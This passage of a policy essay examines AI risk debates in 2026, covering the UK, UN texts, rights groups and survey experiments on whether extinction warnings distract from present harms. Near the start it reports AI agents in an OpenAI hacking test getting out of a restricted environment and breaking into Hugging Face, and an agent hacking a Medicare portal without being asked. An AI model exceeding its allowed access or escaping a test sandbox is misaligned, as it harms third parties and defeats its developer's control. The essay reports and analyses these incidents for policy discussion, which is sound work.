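In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Fatimah (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* that the company ran the test in an environment with restricted internet access. The agents found a way out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, looking for material to help them with the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI identified itself on 21 July.

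The known damage was limited. The attacker stole data over several days, according to *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, a database and internal credentials, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. The agents ran on OpenAI's own computers throughout, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out. They had reached the internet but had not copied themselves to machines that OpenAI could not switch off.

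The damage from the breach was less worrying than how long OpenAI took to learn of it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know about the breach until a week after it happened.

Hugging Face, the victim of the breach, had objected in 2025 to the catastrophic risks on the EU code's list. Little more than a year later, one of the listed risks, loss of control, caused the company real trouble. The breach does not refute the objection, since it was not a catastrophe.

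A similar breach had already happened in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents a minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

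OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first read the email a day and a half later. The company had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Australian ministers reacted strongly to a breach that had hurt almost nobody. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, expressed "extreme concern" and announced an inquiry that would consider criminal charges. He dated the breach to 18 July, a month later than the documents do, which made OpenAI's delay look shorter. The government closed the portal, set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The breach also gave it a new argument for the AI safety law it plans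 for 2027.

The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, conceded that the information was "not particularly sensitive" and had since become public. He was troubled that nobody had asked the agent to break in. Ministers were therefore responding mainly to what such an agent might do next time. In the OECD's terms, the theft of data from Hugging Face was an incident. The Medicare breach did so little damage that it was closer to a hazard, but it still led to a taskforce, an inquiry and a review.

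### Liberty's reply

Liberty published *The harms are here* on 16 September 2026 in response to the Hugging Face breach and the warnings about extinction that followed it. It called the "hype and doom narratives" baffling to outsiders but accepted that the risks "deserve our attention and scrutiny". It wanted the government to act on risks that were dangerous and imminent, as in cyber security, but warned that panic about future harms must not divert attention from "the harms that have already arrived".

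This was more moderate than the 2023 letter, which Liberty had signed and which dismissed existential risks as remote speculation. The incidents probably helped change its tone, since it mentioned the Hugging Face breach in its opening sentence. But a joint letter seldom expresses exactly what each signatory thinks, so the shift may be smaller than it looks.

Liberty gave three examples of government systems that had gone wrong. The strongest is the arrest of Alvi Choudhury. According to Liberty, facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect in a city he had never visited. The match led directly to an actual harm to a named person.

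Another example is a student who missed a university place in 2020, when the pandemic had forced the cancellation of exams in England and an algorithm lowered her grades on the basis of her school's past results. The algorithm was a statistical formula, unlike the systems that most current AI policy addresses, and the government abandoned its grades within days, after protests. The case shows that an automated decision can wrong many people, and that a government can reverse one quickly when the victims are visible and angry.

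The weakest example is a couple whose marriage application was refused because one partner was Greek and an algorithm had flagged them as possible fraudsters. Liberty attributes the algorithm to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the welfare system, but the Home Office investigates sham marriages. Liberty also does not explain how the flag led to the refusal. If the tool belongs to the Home Office, the example concerns immigration control and is not evidence about welfare.

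Errors like this matter because the case for present harms depends on documenting them. When someone says a harm has happened, others can ask who suffered it and which system was responsible, but they can only ask for good reasons when the warning is about a future catastrophe.

Liberty also predicted that without safeguards "more people will be misidentified", and argued against waiting for a tragedy before limiting the power that AI gives to governments. It was applying to surveillance the same precautionary reasoning that people who worry about catastrophe use. It proposed basing the government's AI strategy on human rights.

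### Burnham's call for human control

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face breach. He was at first fairly reserved about AI risks. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that MPs questioned him in September, after the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the risk of AI ending the species within ten years at more than 10%. Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security, but said it could also help keep people safer.

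He was much more alarmed on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that the world was at a "tipping point". He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes. The Institute wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, so AI that improves itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". It believed that AI's capabilities could outgrow people's ability to control them, though it remained "highly uncertain". It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

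Burnham repeated the Institute's uncertainty to the MPs, but his office left it out of the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which quotes him as saying that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". In January 2025, the government's press office had made a benefit sound more certain than the underlying document did, and now it did the same for a risk. Officials seem to drop qualifications from whichever claims support current policy.

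The announcement sets out four "guardrails" for an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt under Britain's presidency in 2027:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

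Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The government allocated another £500 million to test frontier AI, fund cyber defence and protect schools, hospitals and councils.

The only harm the announcement describes as having happened is a cyberattack on the DWP, which had forced some services offline the week before. Investigators were still at work, and the announcement said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" that AI tools had enabled it. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports, without that caveat, that Burnham told the MPs AI tools had enabled the attack. The announcement does not mention bias, facial recognition, automated decisions about welfare, or the breaches of Hugging Face and Medicare.

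The DWP attack justifies spending on cyber defence, but it is weak evidence for the main warning, about AI developing beyond human control, because the attacker used AI as a tool. The agent breaches would have been more relevant, because in both cases the developer lost control of its own system.

Burnham also told the MPs that AI "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm", which implies that none of the harm it had already caused was significant. A man whom police arrested because of a false match would call that significant harm. Burnham may have meant harm on a much larger scale, but he did not say so.

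### What the incidents vindicate

Supporters of frontier safety saw the breaches as confirmation of their concerns. The PoliticsHome opinion piece *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* said that "science fiction meets science fact" and asked the government to prepare in case developers cannot reliably control their systems. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn’t trust AI* predicted that "AI doomers" would use the incident to demand more oversight, and conceded that "they have a point".

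In 2023, the governments at Bletchley named "unintended issues of control" among their main concerns about frontier AI, and cybersecurity as an area of special concern. The incidents of 2026 involved both. The signatories of the open letter were wrong to treat the whole subject as remote, at least if they meant more than three years away. OpenAI was also slow to notice what its agents had done, which supports the argument for outside checks, since a company cannot report an incident it has not found.

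The breaches do not confirm the most extreme warnings, which describe an AI that adopts goals of its own and resists being switched off. In each case, the agent was working on a task that people had given it, but used means that nobody had authorised. Dubach adds that the agents' tools, permissions and monitoring shaped what happened at Hugging Face. On this view, much of the remedy is ordinary security work, such as stricter limits on what an agent in a test can reach. Someone who estimated the risk of extinction at 1% before the breaches had a reason to raise the estimate, but could not tell from the breaches by how much.

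Supporters can also claim a political gain. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie argues that low awareness limited public support for regulation in 2024, whereas recent polls put that support as high as 89%. The incidents may have contributed to the increase, but so may two more years of people using AI products and hearing warnings from the companies that make them.

### Whether rights groups lost attention

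Nobody appears to have measured whether rights groups gained or lost attention after the breaches, so the evidence is indirect. The groups' clearest loss, the removal of bias from the Institute's remit, came more than a year before the breaches, so the breaches did not cause it. Burnham's announcement suggests that the groups had not recovered by November 2026. His office named the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the people he had consulted, and said he would consult OpenAI's too, but it named no union or rights group. He may have met some without announcing it, but critics could still easily have repeated the 2023 complaint about who gets a hearing.

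Warnings about frontier AI also seem to have helped rights groups make their case. In August 2026, Open Rights Group published *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper by the legal scholar Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott. It calls for human rights assessments before a public body uses an AI system, regular audits, mandatory incident reporting and an independent regulator. Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs each wrote a foreword. The Liberal Democrat, Victoria Collins, began hers with the AI companies' own warnings, took them as a signal that "the moment to act is now", and went on to discuss fraud, artists' rights and the protection of human rights in public services. For her, at least, concern about frontier AI was a reason to pay more attention to present harms.

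Both the paper's demands and Burnham's guardrails include incident reports and independent checks. But Burnham wants them for the companies that develop frontier models, while Open Rights Group wants them for the government departments that use AI. This gives rights groups a new argument, because a government that accepts such checks in principle for OpenAI will find it harder to explain why a police force should not have them.

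Attention to frontier risk has also produced little binding law. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced them, as the Green MP Siân Berry complains in another of the forewords. The Institute still depends on the companies' cooperation. In September 2026, AJ Bell relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the Institute. Over three years, attention to frontier risk led to a summit, a well-funded institute and a proposed international agreement, and attention to present harms led to a smaller programme on bias, but neither led to a general law on AI in Britain.

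The distraction argument therefore explains only part of the rights groups' difficulty. Attention to catastrophe may have kept them out of the summit and their concerns out of the Institute's remit, but the government's wish to use more AI is the larger obstacle to regulating the systems it uses itself. Mackenzie-Gray Scott counts more than 1,500 public contracts for AI, with a reported value of £3.35 billion. Ritchie, who wants stricter rules for frontier models, also expects Burnham to keep accelerating the use of AI in public services.

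Governments also find it easier to act when someone else is at fault. Albanese could blame an American company for the Medicare breach, and Burnham could blame an unknown attacker for the damage to the DWP. But when a police force arrests the wrong man, the state has to investigate itself. Burnham was keenest to act on cyber security, and his government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require energy, water and health services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Even there, ministers have so far promised only to review whether the rules should apply to the government's own services.

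## United Nations texts and the digital rights coalition's reply

Burnham's office could word its AI announcement however it liked, but diplomats who want the United Nations General Assembly to adopt a text without a vote need wording that almost all 193 member states can accept. In 2024 they found such wording for a resolution and a compact that deal with AI. In both, governments hedged the benefits of AI as well as the harms, so neither text is good evidence for the complaint that officials state benefits more firmly than harms. The texts better fit the complaint that officials describe documented harm as merely possible.

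### Resolution 78/265

The United States led the negotiations on UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which is non-binding and covers only non-military AI. Mishra (2024) reports in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* that the Assembly adopted it on 21 March 2024 with the backing of more than 120 other countries.

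In the preamble, governments wrote that safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems "have the potential to accelerate and enable progress" towards the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which cover matters such as poverty, health and education. They wrote that the "improper or malicious" design and use of AI poses "risks that could" reinforce inequality, lead to discrimination, undercut human rights and "increase the potential risk for accidents". The words "risks", "could", "potential" and "risk" all hedge the reference to accidents.

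"Have the potential to" and "could" are about equally cautious, and differ more in what governments applied them to. Governments defined safe, secure and trustworthy systems as ones that, among other things, fully respect human rights, and then recognised the potential of such systems to promote human rights. A system that wrongly stops people's benefits does not meet that definition, so the harm to its victims is never counted against the kind of AI the Assembly was promoting. The drafters did treat a lack of "adequate safeguards" as improper, which could cover a well-meaning welfare office, but the office would first have to admit that its own use of AI was improper.

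Governments stated one problem as fact when they recognised "existing" divides in AI and other digital technology and wrote that developing countries "face unique challenges in keeping pace".

The governments were firmer in the operative paragraphs, which set out what the Assembly wants countries to do. Paragraph 5 called on countries to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems "that are impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". By including "cease", the governments at least allowed that some of them might already be using such systems. They also encouraged "effective redress", where appropriate, for people harmed by automated decisions.

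The gravest items in the preamble are accidents and threats from malicious actors, and it does not mention extinction. But according to the United Nations' account of the meeting, the American representative introducing the text spoke of the many existential challenges that AI poses.

### The Global Digital Compact

Six months later, governments agreed on the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, a set of commitments on digital technology with a separate objective for AI. Under that objective, they described both benefits and harms as potential, but emphasised the scale of only the benefits. They recognised the "immense potential" of AI to speed up progress on all the development goals, and promised to address "potential negative impacts" of new digital technologies on jobs and the environment.

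Elsewhere in the Compact, the same governments described similar harms as real. In a principle on sustainability, they promised to minimise the "negative environmental impacts" of digital technologies, without the word "potential". In the passage on online safety, they wrote that they "must urgently counter" violence, including sexual violence, that "occurs through or is amplified by the use of technology". But a little further on, they asked companies to counter "potential harms, including hate speech and discrimination" from content made with AI.

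This change of wording may simply have come about because diplomats had already agreed on language for older kinds of online abuse, after years of discussion, but not yet for AI. A lack of evidence does not explain it, because the fake nudes of schoolgirls in Almendralejo had made news around the world a year earlier.

The aims also softened during the negotiations. The objective in the first draft of the Global Digital Compact was to "govern" emerging technologies, including AI. In a revised draft, it was to "strengthen international governance" of them, and in the final version to "enhance" it. In its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024), the rights group Global Partners Digital had asked negotiators to build on the operative language of resolution 78/265. The negotiators did commit themselves to human rights law throughout the life cycle of digital technologies, but under the objective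 on AI they did not call on anyone to stop using any system.

### Why diplomats hedge

The need for consensus is the best-documented reason. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, says successive revisions left the Compact "increasingly vague in its formulations to secure broad diplomatic consensus". A government that dislikes a sentence can hold up the whole text, but hardly any will object to "AI could lead to discrimination", because it contains no accusation.

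Avoiding blame is probably another reason. If diplomats write that AI has led to discrimination, somebody will ask who discriminated, and the answer may be a government in the room or a company from a country represented there. There is little direct evidence of what the negotiators were thinking, but they stated the digital divides as fact, which fits this explanation because no single government or company is to blame for those divides. Developing countries, which form a majority of the Assembly, also had good reason to insist on that wording.

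The vagueness also has a benefit for campaigners. No government demanded a vote on resolution 78/265, so a rights group in any country can now quote paragraph 5 to its own ministers. By contrast, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, so nobody can hold them to it.

### Sorting risks by who is vulnerable

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence had more freedom in writing *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), because its members served in a personal capacity and needed only what they called a majority consensus. The report said that biased AI and "invidious AI-enabled surveillance are increasingly documented", and that remedies for harm were "often notable primarily for their absence".

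They were also more skeptical of AI's benefits than governments had been. They wrote that opportunities "could" improve economies and societies "if realized", and that some claims about AI in science "might be hyped". In a footnote they asked for "rigorous assessment by domain experts" of AI's claimed benefits. But they illustrated benefits much more concretely than harms. They cited a database of more than 200 million predicted protein structures that over two million scientists had used, while their chapter on risks gave general descriptions instead of particular cases.

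Their most useful idea was a different way of sorting risks. Many lists start from what an AI system can do. The Advisory Body called a complete list of AI risks for all time "a fool's errand", and proposed starting from who is at risk, where they are and who should be accountable. It grouped the vulnerabilities under four headings:

- **Individuals:** their dignity, health and safety, their civil liberties, and their chances of education, work and housing.
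- **Politics and society:** discrimination against groups, effects on children and older people, security, elections, trust and cultural diversity.
- **Economy:** concentrated power, dependence on technology, unequal opportunities, and both the underuse and the overuse of AI.
- **Environment:** excessive use of energy, water and minerals.

The Advisory Body used children to show what this reveals. Suppose a school buys a tutoring chatbot. An official with a list of capabilities might file its data collection under privacy, its flattery under manipulation and its mistakes under reliability, and find each tolerable. An official who starts from the child will notice that all three affect the same child for years, while the child is still forming habits and a self-image. The measures in the Advisory Body's report include child impact assessments, long-term research on children's development,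 and recognition of a right to disengage from the technology.

The approach might also have changed the result in Brussels, where fake nudes were left off the compulsory list partly because older models can also make them. An official who thinks first about the women and girls pictured would hardly care which model made the images.

Asking who is vulnerable works less well for catastrophes. It does little to reveal the risk of an engineered pandemic, for example, because that would endanger everybody. The Advisory Body mentioned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems as one example among many under individual health and safety, but it did not list loss of control over AI under any of its four headings. It also did not rank the vulnerabilities, so a minister who can fund only one programme can learn who might be hurt but not whom to protect first.

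In May 2024, the Advisory Body also polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries. It asked how concerned they were that "existing or new" harms would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months, so respondents did not have to decide whether a harm was actual or potential. Most were concerned or very concerned about damage to information integrity (78%), states' use of AI in war (75%) and discrimination (67%). Fewer than half were that concerned about AI systems taking unintended actions on their own.

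The Advisory Body chose the invitees mainly from its own and the UN's contacts, so the results may not represent experts in general. The agent breaches of 2026 do not prove the respondents wrong, because the 18 months ended in November 2025. When the pollsters asked who was most likely to be harmed, 46 of the 188 people who gave a meaningful answer named the global South, and 43 named marginalised communities.

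### The coalition's submission

The Compact also provided for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular UN meeting of governments and other interested groups. Two months before the first meeting, the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) submitted proposals. The coalition's 25 members include Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and Research ICT Africa.

The coalition wanted the Dialogue to move beyond "a narrow focus on 'AI safety'", which it blamed on past AI summits, and to address harms "already experienced in many countries, especially of the Global South". It listed the exploitation of people who label data and moderate content, a lack of decent work protections, unequal access to education and digital infrastructure, violence against women through technology, and dangers from systems already in use. It said policy should start from "lived realities, rather than hypothetical future risks".

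The coalition's criticism of the summits fits Bletchley in 2023 better than the later ones. France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its February 2026 meeting in Delhi the AI Impact Summit. The hosts had dropped "safety" from the name well before the coalition complained, though this does not prove that the agenda changed. Campaigners also used the Delhi summit to prepare for the UN Dialogue in Geneva. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) mentions submissions to the Dialogue that one network of campaigners made during and after the summit.

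The coalition offered little evidence for the harms it said people were already suffering, giving no figures and describing no cases. Unequal access to schools and the internet also existed before AI, and it is more a reason people miss the benefits of AI than a harm that AI causes.

The coalition itself supported acting on some forecasts. It asked for moratoria on high-risk systems, human rights assessments before deployment, and the precautionary principle for environmental damage. The moratoria were meant to help "prevent irreversible harms", which are harms that have not happened yet. In practice, the coalition accepted precaution to protect human rights and applied the word "hypothetical" to risks it thought had received too much attention.

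It also asked the Dialogue to recommend bans, or "red lines", on uses of AI that violate human rights law, and cited resolution 78/265 in support. Campaigners could still use paragraph 5 of the resolution despite its cautious preamble.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 people from 163 countries.

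UN leaders spoke about actual harm more directly than governments had written about it. The secretary-general, António Guterres, named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, spoke of the "dark" side of AI. She cited reports that 99% of deepfakes were sexually suggestive and that 96% targeted women and girls.

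EJIL: Talk! identifies access to AI as the one recurring theme in the governments' statements that might lead to commitments. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan and Türkiye also left out human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred explicitly to human rights law.

The coalition had asked for more attention to harms in the global South, so it was awkward that the main bloc of governments from the South did not raise the rights of the people harmed. The coalition's and the bloc's demands can both be justified, since people may lack useful AI tools and also be harmed by tools their government has bought. But these governments, like Britain's, have little reason to bring up harms they cause themselves.

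Catastrophic risks did not draw attention away from human rights in Geneva either. EJIL: Talk! finds that the statements contained very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. As in the reports by US states, the benefits of AI got more attention than either kind of harm, although many speakers in Geneva were complaining that their countries did not have those benefits yet.

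UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement that the meeting's two co-chairs reported. None includes a ban. First, AI "holds significant promise" and has "wide-ranging" social and economic "implications", a word that can cover harm without confirming that any has occurred. Second, divides in computing power and skills "continue to shape" which countries benefit. Third, protecting human rights, and especially protecting children from "AI-related harms", "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". This is weaker than the Assembly's 2024 wording, which said that human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted". Fourth, countries need to cooperate.

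The meeting did include a session on rights, where panellists discussed unsafe AI companions and discriminatory outcomes and called for red lines, according to eTrade for all. Children's advocates seem to have got the most from the meeting, since children are the only group the co-chairs singled out for protection. *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*, by 5Rights, describes the group's campaign with more than 120 organisations and experts and mentions a new AI Child Safety Pledge. The campaigners wanted companies to prove that a system likely to affect children was safe before launching it. That demand concerns potential harm, though the harm already done to children probably made it persuasive.

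Five civil society coalitions, including the Global Digital Rights Coalition, assessed the Dialogue in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published on 31 July. They welcomed the attention it drew to risks and inequality. But they found the discussion of human rights uneven, thought that women and Indigenous peoples had too little say, and saw few chances for governments and other participants to talk directly. They wanted the next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, to name AI's environmental footprint explicitly.

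The five coalitions no longer contrasted real harms with hypothetical ones. They agreed that "accountability after harm occurs is insufficient" and asked for a precautionary approach to all AI and a right to remedy. They wanted governments to ban or suspend several kinds of system, including those that "meaningfully enhance" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, a danger also on the compulsory list in the EU's code. The document shows that rights groups could put a catastrophic risk on the same list as mass surveillance, but it does not prove that the Global Digital Rights Coalition had changed its mind since May, because four other coalitions helped write it.

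### The scientific panel's report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the other body that the Compact provided for, came closer to the plain account of harm that the coalition wanted. The panel has 40 members, with Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. In its preliminary report, published just before the Dialogue, it stated that AI-generated child abuse material and sexual deepfakes "now circulate more frequently". It cited an estimate that images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South had been manipulated into sexual deepfakes. It also linked chatbots that flatter their users to "documented deaths", though it noted that courts have not yet settled some of the claims about cause.

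The panel wrote that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". But it also reported relevant events that had already happened, such as AI agents violating their instructions. So the panel mostly matched its wording to the evidence.

It described discrimination as a possibility in one section, where it wrote that "biased AI can lead to discrimination", and as a fact in another, where it wrote that current models "exclude and discriminate against many individuals, communities and cultures". It also said that 99% of deepfake videos target girls and women, while Baerbock's figure was 96%. The difference hardly affects the argument, but people who say that a harm has already happened should expect others to check their numbers.

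The panel was nearly as reluctant as the diplomats to say who was responsible. When it described a presidential election that judges had annulled after digital interference, it named Romania only in a footnote. Its account of a 14-year-old boy's suicide called the chatbot "an engagement-driven AI model" and did not name the company. The risk of lawsuits is a good reason for such caution, but the panel did name AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, when it described AI's achievements.

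One of its examples shows that looking only for dangerous capabilities can miss some risks. Between seven and nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. Machine translation to or from Tigrinya has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The danger comes from the software translating badly, so a test for advanced abilities would not find it, but an official who started with the needs of Tigrinya-speaking patients might. The panel did not report that any patient had been hurt, so these errors are a hazard in the OECD's sense, and the hazard already exists.

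UN News (2026) reported that at the launch Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know," and told governments not to wait. The first remark fits the harms that the panel documented. The case for not waiting also rests on what the panel called an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for proof may get it too late to act. This dilemma applies to everyday harms as well as catastrophes. After reviewing cases of election interference, the panel suggested that many countries' rules are still better at addressing harm after it happens than at preventing it. In 2024, however, the Advisory Body had found that people who had been harmed often had no remedy.

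## Experiments on whether warnings about the future crowd out present harms

Rights groups in London, Brussels and Geneva all used some version of the distraction argument, the claim that talk of AI catastrophe takes attention or resources from present harms. Examples of neglected victims cannot prove this claim, because officials may have neglected them for other reasons. Since 2024, researchers have tested part of the argument by showing people warnings about extinction and asking what worries them. The results are evidence against the claim that such warnings distract the public, but they provide much less evidence about whether the warnings distract governments.

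### The argument step by step

A well-known version of the argument appeared in 2023 in the journal *Nature*, whose editors, as *Big bang, low bar* quotes them, wanted people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Editorials seldom explain how the talk does its damage. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, gathered the explanations that critics had offered in the press and arranged them as premises. They began with the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

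- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate the discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
- It leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus their bills on what AI might do in future.

The remaining premise is that these effects distract from the harms AI causes today. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows.

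Swoboda's team asked whether each effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anybody. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. But the team found no evidence that the warnings had caused this, and the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the warnings. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they have also dominated policy discussions about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks.

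There is less evidence about how companies talk. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Google's chief executive called the biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. The first example shows that a company cannot ignore a present harm that embarrasses it in public, but not what its lobbyists ask legislators to focus on.

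As an example of how politicians behave, they cite Governor Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. This is good evidence against a general shift to future risks in California. They concede that Britain's 2023 AI summit emphasised existential risk, but think this is normal for an international meeting, since climate summits also spend more time on global warming than on local air pollution.

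Their main objection to the remaining premise is that attention to one risk does not always reduce attention to another. Someone who starts to worry about extinction may become more suspicious of AI in general. But they accept that there will be some trade-offs. For example, a person worried about bias may want developers to remove toxic material from their training data, while a person worried about extinction may think this a waste of effort.

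Swoboda's team conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported". This is fair on the evidence they considered, but the argument could still be true. Talk of extinction could distract in ways that the four effects leave out, such as by drawing young researchers away from work on bias or changing what foundations fund. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and would benefit if the argument failed. Readers can check the reasoning for themselves, but his affiliation is relevant when judging the choice of examples.

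All four effects concern investors, companies and politicians, so a survey of the public cannot test them. Researchers can test one part of the remaining premise on individuals, namely whether reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. This still matters for policy, because politicians respond partly to what voters care about.

### What headlines about extinction did

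*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments testing whether warnings about future AI risks crowd out concern about present harms. The 10,800 participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Study 1 ran in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

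Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but they had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not tone.

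Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. "Capability" meant how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. "Likelihood" meant how likely the outcome was within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses.

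| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
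| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read the headlines about extinction became more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe but did not become less worried about present harms. Six of the seven ratings of immediate risks rose, although only the rise in Study 1 was clearly more than chance. These ratings would have fallen if the headlines had distracted people.

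The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance at the usual 0.05 threshold after adjustment. This result matches what critics fear. Participants thought immediate harms were no less likely but would matter less, perhaps because a wrongly refused loan seems minor compared with human extinction.

Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 3 partly to see whether their earlier results would hold, and this result did not. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall of more than about a fifth of a point on the ten-point scale is unlikely. But half the people in Study 2 were British, and Study 3 recruited only Americans, so it could not have detected the effect if the headlines distracted only British readers.

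The impact question may also be the weakest of the three. Participants gave existential risks about the same impact rating as immediate ones. Many of them probably gave high scores to anything that sounded serious, rather than believing that human extinction would be no more significant than biased software.

Gilardi told the press, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that respondents were "much more worried about present risks". Respondents did think present harms were more likely, but their equal scores for impact mean they did not think those harms would matter more. Hoes states the main finding more carefully than the article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

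A larger limit is that the experiments measured only the effect of five more headlines. By February 2024, the control group had lived through a year of news about AI and extinction. If that news had already drawn people's concern away from present harms, it would have done so in every group, so comparing the groups would not reveal it. Participants could also raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a minister who spends more on one problem usually has less to spend on others.

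### Which warnings people say they would act on

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 warnings, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, they had 1,063 Americans choose between the warnings to find out which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

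The survey used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random from a set of 18, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each person saw each message about three times. A message scores well if people often pick it as most compelling and seldom as least compelling, and close to zero if they pick it as each about equally often. MaxDiff avoids a common problem with ratings, where people give high marks to everything.

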